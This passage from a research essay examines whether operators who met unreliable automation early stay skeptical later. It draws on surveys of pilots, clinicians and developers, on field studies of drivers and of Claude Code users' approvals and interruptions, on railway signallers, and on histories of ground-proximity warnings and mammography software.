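If pilots do answer partly from shared belief, that belief can create a gap between generations as well as hide one. Two generations may answer differently because they heard different things from instructors and colleagues, even if both saw equally many failures. This could explain Leadens' result. The draft concludes that survey answers mix shared belief with personal experience in unknown proportions, and that researchers who want to know how pilots use automation should watch them fly.

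Shared beliefs can also change for everyone at once. In a 1999 report, Wiener and two colleagues thought that pilots viewed automation favourably partly because it had proved itself to a skeptical profession. If working pilots of every age became more favourable for this reason, that would be a period effect.

### General-aviation, army and student pilots

Other pilot surveys add little evidence for or against a cohort effect. *Determining Appropriate Levels of Automation* (Robertson, 2010), a study for a US Federal Aviation Administration training programme, analysed 180 questionnaires from general-aviation pilots, who fly outside the airlines and the military. Responses to its four statements about trust did not differ significantly by age. But 144 of the 168 pilots who gave their age were 24 or younger and only six were 35 or older, so the survey was very unlikely to detect a difference.

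Flying hours made a difference to only one trust statement, that the pilot knows how to update the flight plan in the navigation system. Pilots with up to 200 hours averaged 2.69, and those with more than 2,500 hours averaged 4.43. However, a pilot can know how to use the equipment without trusting it. The scores run from 0 to 5 on what seems to be a 1-to-5 scale, so "not sure" answers may have counted as zeros and lowered the novices' average. Hours made no significant difference to the most direct trust statement, that the automation will control the aircraft accurately.

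Robertson also found that pilots aged 16 to 24 strongly agreed that manual flying skills are paramount, with an average of 4.38, while those aged 45 or over averaged 2.75. This runs against the stereotype of the older pilot who prefers to fly by hand, but the older group had only four people, so the difference may mean nothing. In a comparison of equipment that included more people, pilots who flew with computer screens in place of dials trusted the automation less than pilots without them, at 3.44 compared with 3.91. Robertson could not say why.

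Feltman and colleagues compared US Army aviators above and below 500 flight hours, partly because many respondents had missed the question about age. Among the more experienced, 84.5 percent agreed that advanced cockpit systems can get a pilot into trouble as easily as out of it, compared with 77 percent of the others. More of the experienced group also thought that some pilots would misuse the systems to stretch the boundaries of safety (45.5 percent, compared with 33.7 percent), though this answer partly reflects distrust of other pilots. The paper gives only percentages, without significance tests. With 77 people in one group and about 95 in the other, chance could easily produce either gap. Feltman and colleagues mention age and cohort effects as possible explanations but did not assess them.

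Bender and Hayden call for research comparing how Generation Z and Generation X pilots use and rely on automation. Their interviews with four instructors and seven trainees show how people who have seen few failures might still learn caution. The instructors stressed manual flying and taught students to fly the aircraft, navigate and communicate before turning to the automation. All seven trainees described good experiences with automation, but six said they would disconnect it and fly by hand if it gave them difficulty.

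### Doctors and other hospital staff

Clinicians' views of AI show no consistent pattern by age or experience, and in one of the larger surveys, more experienced doctors saw less risk in it. Schulz, Kee and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical experience and perception of risk affect the acceptance and trust*, surveyed 319 gastroenterologists in the Asia-Pacific region about AI that finds, classifies or helps remove growths in the bowel. Doctors with less than five years in the specialty rated the risk of using AI at 4.58 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.18 among those with five to ten years, 3.74 among those with 11 to 20 years and 3.51 among those with more than 20.

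Experienced doctors were also somewhat more willing to accept AI, but experience accounted for only about 1.5 percent of the variation in acceptance that other factors left unexplained. The researchers measured trust as well, but did not compare it across levels of experience. Senior doctors may see less risk in the software because they depend less on it and can recognise a growth that it misses.

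An earlier survey of 165 clinicians by the same research group had a similar result. In *Risk Perception, Acceptance, and Trust of Using AI in Gastroenterology Practice*, Goh, Chia and colleagues (2024) reported that more experienced clinicians gave lower risk ratings. The two surveys are not fully independent, because they covered the same region and specialty and some doctors may have answered both.

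*Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2025) surveyed 498 physicians, most of them in radiology, and found no notable link between skepticism and either age or years of practice. But chief physicians were less skeptical than junior ones. This difference may reflect position more than experience, since chiefs may help choose the software, and hospitals may promote people who welcome new technology.

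*Exploring Medical Doctors' Confidence in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the opposite pattern. Doctors aged 25 to 34 gave AI's effect on patient outcomes an average score of 4.2, compared with 3.5 among those aged 55 and over. When doctors were grouped by experience, however, the highest score was 4.3, from those in the middle of the range, with 11 to 20 years of practice. Confidence in AI was high among 80 percent of specialists, 45 percent of general practitioners and 38 percent of surgeons. If the older group had a larger share of surgeons or general practitioners, that alone could lower its average score.

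Survey results can depend on the question, even within one group of doctors. *Artificial intelligence in ophthalmology*, a 2026 survey of eye doctors, asked whether AI or human expertise was more reliable, and whether AI-assisted or manual surgery gave better outcomes.

| Eye doctors | Chose AI as more reliable | Chose AI-assisted surgery for better outcomes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Residents | 20% | 46% |
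| Under 10 years' experience | 26% | 47% |
| Over 10 years' experience | 38% | 20% |

*Artificial intelligence in ophthalmology* found that the most experienced doctors were the most favourable to AI when asked about its reliability but the least favourable when asked about surgery. The difference in the surgery answers was statistically significant, while the difference in the reliability answers just missed the usual threshold. Experienced surgeons may think well of AI in general and still prefer to operate themselves.

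Hospital workers' attitudes toward AI also vary unevenly with experience, which a steady effect of entry year would not produce. In *Perception and Knowledge of Hospital Workers Toward Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 87 percent of those with less than five years' experience believed that AI would improve healthcare, compared with 60 percent of those with five to ten years. But only 26.7 percent of the five-to-ten-year group thought it would improve patient outcomes, compared with 46.2 percent of those with ten to 20 years. Half of those with more than 20 years said they were not comfortable at all using AI in medical practice, though this group was so small that the true figure could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent.

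*Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer* (2026) cites a review of earlier research that found no consensus on whether age affects acceptance of AI. Even so, the belief that older clinicians resist AI is common among clinicians. Some people interviewed for the paper in Northern Ireland described older or more experienced colleagues as reluctant to adopt it.

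Colleagues' opinions affect clinicians' trust in automation, as they seem to affect pilots'. In *From resistance to reliance*, Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 radiologists who had used AI. Ten said that colleagues' views influenced their trust in it, particularly when a respected peer had had a good experience. Surveys of clinicians may therefore reflect a department's shared opinion, as surveys of pilots may reflect an airline's.

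Years in practice are also a poor guide to what a doctor has seen AI do. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (2025), a literature review, found that clinicians who had used AI mostly trusted it more, but that bad experiences might reduce trust. A doctor who qualified in 1995 and a junior colleague may both have first used AI in the same month of 2023, with the same program. Radiologists are a partial exception, because many used computer-aided detection long before today's AI.

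### Software developers

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. In 2024, 43 percent of respondents trusted the accuracy of AI tools and 31 percent distrusted it. In 2025, 33 percent trusted it and 46 percent distrusted it. Experienced developers were the most cautious group in 2025, but they were only slightly less likely than respondents overall to say they highly trusted the tools' output (about 2.6 percent compared with about 3 percent).

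A fall of ten points in a year is too fast to come only from newcomers replacing people who leave. If one developer in 20 left the occupation each year and a newcomer replaced each of them, the share who trust AI could fall by at most five points in a year, and only if everyone who left had trusted it and no newcomer did. At least half the drop would then have to come from developers changing their minds or from different people answering the survey. Similar falls among developers with two years' experience and those with 20 would point to a period effect, but the overall figures cannot show whether this happened.

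Trust fell between the two surveys even though AI coding tools improved. Developers may have been giving the tools harder work. In 2025, 66 percent complained of answers that were almost right, but not quite. The drop in trust weakens the assumption that better equipment never lowers trust. In the hypothetical survey of operators who started in 1991 and 2021, that assumption meant the cohort effect could be no larger than the observed gap. Without it, the effect could be larger.

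Most developers first used AI coding tools within the same few years, whether they had been programming for two years or for 30. The veterans' caution cannot come from having learned to program with unreliable AI, because such tools were not in general use when they started. Developers who began around 2023 did learn that way, when the tools made frequent mistakes. If early failures leave lasting skepticism, these developers should remain more skeptical than both the veterans who trained before them and the newcomers who start on better tools.

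## Records of how drivers and AI agent users change over time

People who say in a survey that they distrust a system may not check it any more closely than those who trust it. Several recent studies instead recorded what drivers and users of AI agents did over weeks or months. People generally watched the automation less, or differently, as they got used to it. Skepticism learned from early failures might fade in the same way. But these studies recorded little about the failures their participants had already experienced, so none can establish a cohort effect.

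### Four weeks in a partly automated car

Partial driving automation steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and take over when necessary. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent such cars to volunteers and filmed them at the wheel. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) analysed four weeks of highway driving by each of 29 people in a Volvo S90. They measured the share of time drivers spent eating, grooming, handling a phone or doing something else that occupied their eyes and hands.

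Volvo's dealers updated the car's automation, called Pilot Assist, twice during the project. Group A drove before either update. Group B drove after the first, which kept the automatic steering working in more places. Group C drove after the second, which made the reminders to hold the wheel more urgent.

| Group and weeks | Hours analysed with Pilot Assist on | Time distracted with Pilot Assist | Time distracted in manual driving |
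|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 5.7% | 12.1% |
| A, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 18.8% | 16.8% |
| B, weeks 1–2 | 2.4 | 7.4% | 12.8% |
| B, weeks 3–4 | 0.6 | 24.7% | 9.6% |
| C, weeks 1–2 | 18.0 | 31.8% | 15.2% |
| C, weeks 3–4 | 7.9 | 33.7% | 18.7% |

At first, groups A and B paid more attention with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the end they paid less. The amounts of driving are very small, however. Group B's final figure comes from ten people who drove for about 36 minutes in total and were distracted for about nine of those minutes. Group A's overall increase in distraction was not statistically significant, although its drivers took both hands off the wheel significantly more often. The earlier paper *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) found a similar rise, but it used largely the same data as group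 A, so it is not independent confirmation.

Some of the increase could have occurred without any driver changing, if the warier drivers stopped using Pilot Assist. Reagan and colleagues think some drivers tried the automation cautiously and decided against it, and group B's use fell by three quarters from the first half of the month to the second.

Drivers in group C used the most polished version of Pilot Assist and, from the start, were distracted for nearly a third of their time with it. This could be a cohort effect, but the researchers had also changed their recruitment and training. They chose people who drove at least 100 highway miles a week, and they emphasised the benefits of the automation, whereas groups A and B had heard more about its limits. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), Reagan could not say for sure that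 the differences between groups came from the software.

The groups also had very different amounts of practice. In the analysed data, the average driver in group C used Pilot Assist for two hours in the first fortnight, compared with 16 to 18 minutes over the whole month in groups A and B. At that rate, group C's drivers would have passed the others' monthly total in about two days. They may have started out as cautious as the others and become less cautious within the first few days.

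Each group also used only one version, so nobody could carry skepticism from the old software to the new. Inviting group A back to drive the updated cars alongside group C would have come much closer to a cohort comparison.

### Learning what the car tolerates

Drivers can adapt to the system that monitors them as well as to the automation itself. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove with Tesla's Autopilot for a month. At the time, Autopilot checked drivers' attention only by sensing small turns of the steering wheel. If it sensed none, it displayed a reminder, then added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

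From the first week to the fourth, initial reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles on Autopilot, while escalated warnings fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Lockouts fell from nine to one, though a single driver accounted for 12 of the month's 16. In the seconds around the initial reminders, the share of time drivers spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share spent looking away from both the road and the car's display rose by nine. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a warning ended.

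These drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car before its warnings escalated, so the escalated warnings alone would wrongly suggest that they had become more careful. The initial reminders are also an imperfect measure, because about half of them came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. Mueller and colleagues examined behaviour only around the warnings, so attention during the rest of each trip may have changed differently.

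Larger samples and a better measure of practice support the finding that attention falls with use. In *Exploring Driver Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation (L2)*, Klauer, Han and colleagues grouped the driving of 82 newcomers to partial automation by hours of use (under three, three to eight, or more than eight). With practice, risky activities such as texting became more common while the automation was on and less common when drivers could have switched it on but hadn't. Growing comfort with a borrowed car would probably have increased texting in both conditions, so the automation itself seems to have mattered.

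Klauer and colleagues left out 38 of the original project's 120 drivers because those drivers had used the automation for three hours or less in total. Some may have had few suitable trips, but people who disliked the automation would also be in this group. If bad early experience makes people avoid a system, an analysis that requires several hours of use will miss many of the people that experience affected most.

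Paying less attention does not always mean worse calibration. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) found that drivers paid less attention to driving after six weeks of practice with partial automation, at least on simpler roads. In a companion study of everyday driving, people used the automation more than 70 percent of the time throughout a six-to-eight-week period, but less when the driving was demanding. Their reliance, measured by use, thus stayed steady over a period in which attention can decline.

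Users of Tesla's more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving, described similar choices in interviews for *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). One avoided using it on city streets because it made more bad decisions there, and another used it only on a stretch of road where it did well. Such drivers might look skeptical in a record of total hours, but their trust could be well matched to what the car can do. Some users also needed time to adjust when updates changed the car's behaviour, so an update can make earlier experience less useful even when it improves the car.

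MIT AgeLab's *April Updates on AgeLab Driving Research* (2026) describes a US investigation of two recent crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system. Both drivers were distracted, and one had also been drinking. The crashes show that inattention can be deadly, but two cases cannot show whether drivers pay less attention the longer they use such a system.

Serious failures are too rare on the road for a month-long study to capture many, so most evidence on how trust recovers comes from simulators. In these studies, trust rises while an automated car drives without error, drops after a malfunction and recovers within the same session if nothing else goes wrong. Trust does not drop among drivers who were told beforehand why the car might malfunction. Recovery within a session does not show whether a frightening failure on a real road would affect a driver for years.

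### Approving and interrupting an AI agent

Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, writes and runs software for users. Until August 2026 it normally asked permission before each action, though users could choose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 used it. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

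Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

This combination could reflect a change in monitoring style. Suppose an agent needs ten steps to fix a bug, and the sixth would delete a useful file. A new user who approves each step can refuse the sixth. An experienced user lets the agent run, watches it, and stops it when she sees that it is about to delete the file. Both prevent the mistake, but the record shows ten approval requests and no interruptions for the new user, and no requests and one interruption for the experienced user. Complacent users would probably auto-approve more actions without interrupting more often.

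A simple calculation suggests that the switch to automatic approval does not explain the whole increase in interruptions. Suppose the interruption rate depends only on the type of session, and that sessions of both types have equally many turns. If *m* is the rate in sessions with manual approval and *a* is the rate in sessions with automatic approval, then:

new users: 0.8*m* + 0.2*a* = 5 percent

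experienced users: 0.6*m* + 0.4*a* = 9 percent

The solution is an interruption rate of 1 percent with manual approval (*m*) and 21 percent with automatic approval (*a*). A 21-fold difference seems too large, so experienced users probably also interrupt more within the same type of session, perhaps because they know better what to look for. Anthropic notes that they may also set the agent harder tasks, which need more human input.

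Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching an error. Anthropic had its model sort a sample of interruptions by reason. In 32 percent, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

The people who reached 750 sessions were also unusually heavy users. They had at most five months to do so before Anthropic published the results, so they must have averaged about five sessions a day. People who started badly and gave up could appear only among the newer users, which may explain some of the apparent growth in trust.

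Manual approval can be careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. New users who approve every step may therefore be checking much less than they appear to, and may lose little protection when they stop approving manually.

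The testers had no projects of their own at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check. But real users also approved 97 percent of permission requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless. The same users rejected 39 percent of the agent's proposed plans, so they were willing to disagree with it when asked about the overall approach.

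People can also check an agent's work after it is finished. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers 230 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) that agents wrote and projects accepted in May and June 2026. Someone other than the author reviewed 55.7 percent of them. The share varied by agent, from 33.3 percent for Claude Code to 87.5 percent for Cursor. Differences this large could easily hide an effect of users' own histories, especially if people with different histories choose different agents.

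On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default on several subscription plans, so any later rise in automatic approval will be weak evidence about trust. The change also created two groups of users with different early experience. People who joined in July started out approving each action, while many who joined in September never had to. If the July group still interrupts more often than the September group after the same number of sessions, early habits of supervision may have lasted, though this would not show whether early failures have a lasting effect.

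### Signallers who step in

Railway signallers have worked with automation for much longer than users of AI agents have. Parts of the British network have used Automated Route Setting for decades. It sets each train's route according to the timetable and decides which train goes first when some are late. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed experienced signallers in four control centres for 90 minutes and compared their behaviour with their answers to a trust questionnaire.

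Signallers rarely switch the system off. More often they block it on one section of track, or set a route before it can. The system does not show in advance which route it will set, so they have to predict when it will make a poor decision. Signallers behaved quite differently from one another even when their workstation conditions were very similar. Those who intervened more, or spent more time on activities other than signalling, also differed from their colleagues on some aspects of trust.

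Understanding the automation was the strongest aspect of trust in the study, whereas laboratory experiments have usually found that reliability and competence matter most. One likely reason is that a signalling system must be highly reliable before it is installed, so opinions about its reliability can differ less. An experienced signaller may step in because she knows how the system behaves, even if she doesn't generally distrust it. In a record of her interventions, that knowledge would look the same as skepticism left over from early failures.

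Balfe and colleagues treat interventions as disuse of the automation, while Anthropic sees interruptions as a possible sign of active monitoring. Either could be right, depending on what the automation would have done without the intervention. Researchers could simulate the same trains without the signaller's interventions and see whether delays increased. Signallers whose interventions reduced delays would be well calibrated, however often they stepped in. But observing each signaller only once could not show whether their behaviour had changed over the years or depended on when they started.

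### The missing record of early failures

When software improves, its users can appear to trust it more. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per Claude Code session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have stepped in less because they trusted the agent more or because it made fewer mistakes. The work people do with the agent also changes. In a later analysis covering seven months, Anthropic found that the share of sessions spent on debugging had fallen by nearly half.

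The driving studies collected little about earlier bad experiences. Reagan and colleagues asked how often participants had driven with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed but not steering. Twenty-two of the 29 had never done so, and the answers of the other seven did not show whether it had worked well. Mueller and colleagues chose people with no experience of partial automation, which makes it easier to see how newcomers adapt but excludes anyone who had learned on a worse system.

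The most useful addition to these records would be how long each person used their first version of the system and how often that version failed on a fixed set of tasks. This failure rate does not depend on the user. A count of the failures each person noticed would be less reliable, because careful people notice more failures and ambitious people give the system harder work.

This variable would still be tied to experience and test date unless people who started at the same time used different versions, as at the two hospitals described earlier, which replaced their software in different years. When companies release an update in waves, they could arrange this by choosing at random which users receive it first. Once everyone had the update, researchers could give the same tasks to early and late recipients, including those who had stopped using the system.

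It would be wrong to delay a safety repair for research, but delaying an ordinary improvement by a few weeks for one group would do little harm. Researchers could then check every few months whether that group remained more cautious than the others.

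## Ground-proximity warnings and mammography software: two histories of early false alarms

Records of drivers and AI agent users contain little about the failures people met when they started. The early problems of two older technologies are better documented. Ground-proximity warnings, which tell pilots that they may be about to fly into the ground, gave frequent false alarms in the 1970s and far fewer later. Computer-aided detection, the forerunner of today's mammography AI, spread through American clinics after 1998 but did not make radiologists more accurate. In both cases, one generation of operators had a worse introduction to the technology than the next generation did, which is close to a natural experiment. But the published data on pilots' responses do not separate older crews from younger ones, and the evidence on radiologists is little better.

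### How the first ground-proximity warnings worked

Crews sometimes fly a sound aircraft into a hillside or the sea because they have lost track of where they are. The first ground-proximity warning systems tried to prevent this with a radio altimeter, which measures the height above the ground directly below. An alarm sounded if the aircraft was descending too fast near the ground, if the ground was rising too quickly beneath it, or if it was too low without its landing gear down. Because the altimeter pointed only downwards, the system could not detect a cliff ahead, and it could give a false alarm when an aircraft flew safely over a ridge.

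Unwanted warnings once occurred on as many as one in ten approaches, according to a Boeing paper described in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-81-19 and -20* (1981). Some training manoeuvres also set off the alarm, which further damaged its credibility.

Even so, the system prevented crashes. Porter and Loomis (1981) found about 18 serious incidents in which this system or a similar one on the ground gave the first alert, and apparently the only alert in six of them. The British Civil Aviation Authority's *Human factors in accidents due to controlled flight into the ground* (1985) examined 17 fatal crashes into high ground. Eleven of the aircraft had no working system, and a warning and a correct response could probably have prevented nine of those eleven crashes.

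### Pilots who waited

After hearing many false alarms, people often respond late to a true one or ignore it, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Boeing described a "delayed response syndrome" among pilots, who took 5 to 15 seconds or longer to react to a ground-proximity warning, compared with the normal 1 to 4 seconds for a critical warning. Boeing thought false alarms had taught crews to check their instruments or look outside before acting. Many warnings also came while controllers were guiding the aircraft by radar, so crews found it hard to believe they were in danger.

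The National Transportation Safety Board saw this syndrome in two Boeing 727 crashes. Near Pensacola, Florida, in 1978, a pilot continued descending towards the water for nine seconds while the alarm sounded. The flight engineer then switched it off, wrongly believing someone had ordered him to. On Tenerife in 1980, a crew had five seconds' warning before hitting a mountain ridge.

Distrust explains the Pensacola crash better than the Tenerife crash. When the alarm sounded at Tenerife, the pilot applied full thrust and reversed the aircraft's turn. Someone who thought the alarm was false probably would not have done that. But the pilot did not climb, which would have cleared the ridge. The Civil Aviation Authority describes two crashes, one possibly Tenerife, where crews reacted to the warning but flew level when they should have climbed. Better instructions might have helped these crews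 more than greater trust. The American investigators examined the procedures of 12 airlines and found that only five both required an immediate pull-up and explained how to perform it.

Researchers also disagreed about how much harm the false alarms did. *The performance of warning systems in avoiding controlled-flight-into-terrain (CFIT) accidents* (1982) concluded that the systems had dramatically reduced accidents and found no evidence that false alarms had caused any. The two views are partly compatible, since a system can prevent many crashes while its false alarms contribute to one or two.

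The American investigators reported that design improvements had virtually eliminated nuisance warnings by 1981. They still worried that pilots doubted the system, which suggests that skepticism persisted after its cause was mostly gone. But 1981 was only a few years after the worst period, and many of the same pilots were still flying.

The Bureau of Air Safety Investigation's *The Operation of Ground Proximity Warning Systems (GPWS)* (1995) reviews 113 Australian warnings from 1994. Crews classified 66 as nuisances, 21 as technical faults and 26 as genuine. They took no action after 51 of the warnings, mostly because they could see the terrain, and the investigators concluded that crews tended to look before acting.

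This caution was selective. Crews responded appropriately to 16 of the 19 genuine warnings for which the review recorded a response, and they also acted at once on 23 of the nuisance warnings. But some of the warnings they called nuisances were valid. A pilot who mistakes a valid warning for a false alarm becomes more skeptical for no good reason, and colleagues who hear the story could become more skeptical too.

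Airlines can also write skepticism about warnings into their rules, which new pilots then follow. In 1981, one of the 12 airlines let crews skip the pull-up if the warning was clearly due to a malfunction or there was clearly no danger. Gurney (2006), a safety specialist working with the Flight Safety Foundation, was still objecting to procedures whose conditional checks gave crews a dangerous "opt out".

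### The system that knows where the mountains are

The successor, introduced in the 1990s, combines the aircraft's position, ideally from satellite navigation, with a stored map of the world's terrain, obstacles and runways. It projects the flight path forward and gives a caution, then a more urgent warning, if the path conflicts with the terrain. This gives crews more time to react than the old system did. IATA's *Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)* (2019), written with the manufacturer Honeywell, acknowledges that false warnings had made pilots distrust the first generation.

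False alarms became much rarer, but they still outnumbered genuine ones. Flight International's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots* reports that false and nuisance warnings were about seven times as frequent as genuine ones in a British study covering April 2005 to March 2006. The study estimated that British crews would receive about 26 of the most urgent warnings per million flights. Honeywell's figure was as high as 60 per million, according to FlightGlobal.

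At those rates, a pilot who makes 500 flights a year would hear a warning about once in 33 to 77 years. Suppose a veteran made 300 approaches in the worst period and heard 30 warnings, all false. Under the simple counting rule, she expects the next warning to be false with a probability of 31/32, or 97 percent. Thousands of flights without a warning on the new system don't change this estimate, because they are evidence of how often the system sounds, not of how often its warnings are true. Outside a simulator, she may never hear another warning, so under this rule her skepticism could last her whole career, even though she flies with the new system every day.

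Under the same rule, a newcomer who has heard no warnings starts by estimating that 50 percent of them are false. If seven in eight (87.5 percent) are false, the veteran's estimate is closer to the truth. But the veteran should still pull up whenever she cannot see the terrain, because a one-in-eight chance of hitting a mountain is far worse than an unnecessary climb. Her habit of checking the warning first is dangerous even if her estimate is accurate.

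The available measurements do not show that older crews respond more slowly, but they are poorly suited to the question. *À la Mode* (Darby, 2012) reports Honeywell's analysis of data from more than 18 million flights, in which pilots who responded to an alert most often did so within about two seconds. This looks much faster than Boeing's 5 to 15 seconds, and would suggest that the old distrust had faded.

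But the comparison is unfair. The new system stops recording ten seconds after an alert, so a pilot who took 15 seconds would not appear among the responses. Honeywell also counted a small upward movement of the aircraft's nose as a response, and its records lack the date and weather. Many pilots who did nothing may have been flying in clear daylight, when their procedures did not require them to pull up.

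The British study is somewhat more informative because flight recorders captured 12 genuine warnings, and all 12 crews reacted well within the expected time. Some of these crews may have included pilots who learned on the old system, since a pilot who was 25 in 1975 was 55 in 2005. With only 12 crews of unknown age, the study cannot rule out a cohort effect, but it shows no sign of a large one.

Pilots also seem to have liked the new system. The aviation journalist David Learmount quoted an American Airlines manager as saying it had "almost universal acceptance among the line crews". Many of those crews would have flown with its predecessor. But the manager was speaking for the first airline to commit to installing the system across its fleet, and his impression is weaker evidence than a survey would be.

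### Ignoring warnings without a bad start

Pilots who never used the early equipment also ignore warnings. *Negative transfer of training* (Landman, Mol and colleagues, 2023) tested 38 airline pilots with an average age of about 40, most too young to have flown in the 1970s. During simulator practice at a Swiss mountain airport, half heard a ground-proximity warning and were told by an instructor to carry on. All 38 later received an unexpected warning near the same place. Thirteen of the 19 who had practised ignoring the warning responded, compared with 12 of the 19 who had not.

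Seven pilots in the second group continued their approach even though nobody had taught them to. Those who continued generally said they could see where they were going and suspected a fault. In the first group, six pilots said the practice session had influenced their decision, and four of them continued. One dismissed alarm is a far weaker experience than months of false alarms on real flights, and it may be too little to change most people's behaviour, especially when the instructor adds that they should normally respond.

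NBAA (2026), the American trade association for business aviation, reports that pilots' response rates to terrain warnings are "generally quite poor", in cloud as well as in clear weather. The head of its working group suggests that some crews may not see the warnings as legitimate, or may think they have more time than they do. NBAA is surveying pilots to find out why. The survey would also provide a rough test for a cohort effect if it asked pilots which warning system they first flew with and how often it gave false alarms.

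Some of today's new pilots are also getting false warnings early in their careers. Interference with satellite navigation can give the newer system a false position, which triggers a warning to pull up over flat ground or at cruising height. ICAO (2026), the United Nations' aviation agency, lists sudden climbs in response to these false warnings as the most severe threat from such interference. KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, cites an estimate that interference affects around 900 flights a day, though not all of them receive a false warning. The president of the international pilots' federation told reporters he feared pilots would become desensitised.

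This reverses the usual pattern, in which the veterans had the unreliable equipment. A pilot who joined in 2010 may have spent a decade with few false alarms, while a recruit on an affected route hears several in her first year. It also offers a better natural experiment than the 1970s did, because recruits who join in the same year fly different routes. Several years later, once recruits from affected and unaffected routes are flying the same ones, an airline could compare how quickly the two groups respond to simulated warnings.

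Differences in maintenance could serve the same purpose. IATA reports that 44 percent of the newer system's terrain-awareness alerts occurred because its database lacked the destination runway. The runway was often missing because the airline had not installed an update. Two pilots who started in the same year on the same type of aircraft could therefore have had very different early experiences.

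### Controllers who kept responding

False alarms do not always lead operators to ignore alerts. Air traffic controllers receive a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close together. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar records to examine 497 alerts at five American control centres. They checked whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, and how long the change took.

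Overall, 47 percent of the alerts were false. Controllers at the centres with more false alerts did not miss more true ones or respond to them later, which is evidence against a cry-wolf effect. Aircraft also did not come too close together more often at those centres. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

That last finding probably explains the others. Controllers watch the traffic on radar all the time, so when an alert sounds, they have usually already seen the conflict or can confirm it at a glance. A crew flying in cloud has no comparable view of the ground. Lasting skepticism may therefore do less damage where operators have good information of their own.

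The study provides limited evidence about cohorts. It covered only five centres, so a modest effect could have gone undetected, and the published summary does not compare controllers by age or by the alerts they had learned on. The result may also not hold where false alarms are much more common. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, reported that 62 percent of American en route conflict alerts were nuisance alerts. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts judged 313 of 315 alerts in one West African airspace to be false, which would give controllers there good reason to pay the alerts little attention.

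### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Radiologists can examine the image for themselves, which makes them more like controllers than like pilots in cloud. Early computer-aided detection software marked patterns on a mammogram that resembled cancer, such as clusters of calcium specks or dense masses. The radiologist was supposed to read the images without the marks first, then display the marks and look again at those places.

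Nearly all the marks were bound to be false, because few women who attend screening have cancer. Suppose that five women in 1,000 have it and that the software makes an average of two false marks per examination. After 1,000 examinations, a radiologist will have dismissed about 2,000 false marks, and the software will have marked at most five cancers. She will probably have found most of those before looking at the marks. The software can therefore seem useless to someone who uses it every day, even if it occasionally catches a cancer she missed.

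American regulators approved the first software for detecting breast cancer on mammograms in 1998, and clinics adopted it widely once insurers paid for it. Early experiments had suggested that it would help, but large studies of everyday practice, led by Joshua Fenton in 2007 and Constance Lehman in 2015, found no gain in accuracy.

Radiologists could therefore have become skeptical either by seeing the software's false marks themselves or by reading the studies. Only personal experience would clearly separate users from their colleagues. The studies would have lowered everyone's opinion at about the same time (a period effect), and supervisors could still be passing that opinion on to trainees.

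### Are former users more skeptical of today's AI?

Researchers often suggest that they are, but the study that seems most relevant did not report a test of this. Allegretto's *Breast radiologists interested in using AI, but with a catch* describes a survey by Nathaniel Hendrix and colleagues, who invited 150 American radiologists who regularly read mammograms. The 66 who took part completed a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between imaginary products that differ in several features, to reveal which features matter to them.

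Between 46 and 60 percent of the radiologists intended to adopt any of the AI tools on offer. Another 26 to 33 percent were enthusiastic but would be put off by features they disliked. At most 28 percent were in neither group, so outright opposition was uncommon in a specialty with long exposure to the earlier software.

Hendrix and colleagues raised the possibility that experience with computer-aided detection had affected radiologists' attitudes. This was a reason for the study, not a result. Testing it would have required comparing the choices of former users with those of other radiologists of similar age and training.

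The participants' preferences do fit the idea. Radiologists wanted to see the AI's marks only after finishing their own review, and they favoured a tool that would catch 94 percent of cancers while marking fewer than 25 percent of examinations. People tired of false marks might well choose such a tool, but so might anyone who understood screening. If five women in 1,000 have cancer and the tool marks 250 examinations, about 245 of those will be false alarms, and willingness to accept that many does not suggest deep distrust.

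The most direct comparison remains the one by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, who found no significant difference but had only about 27 former users.

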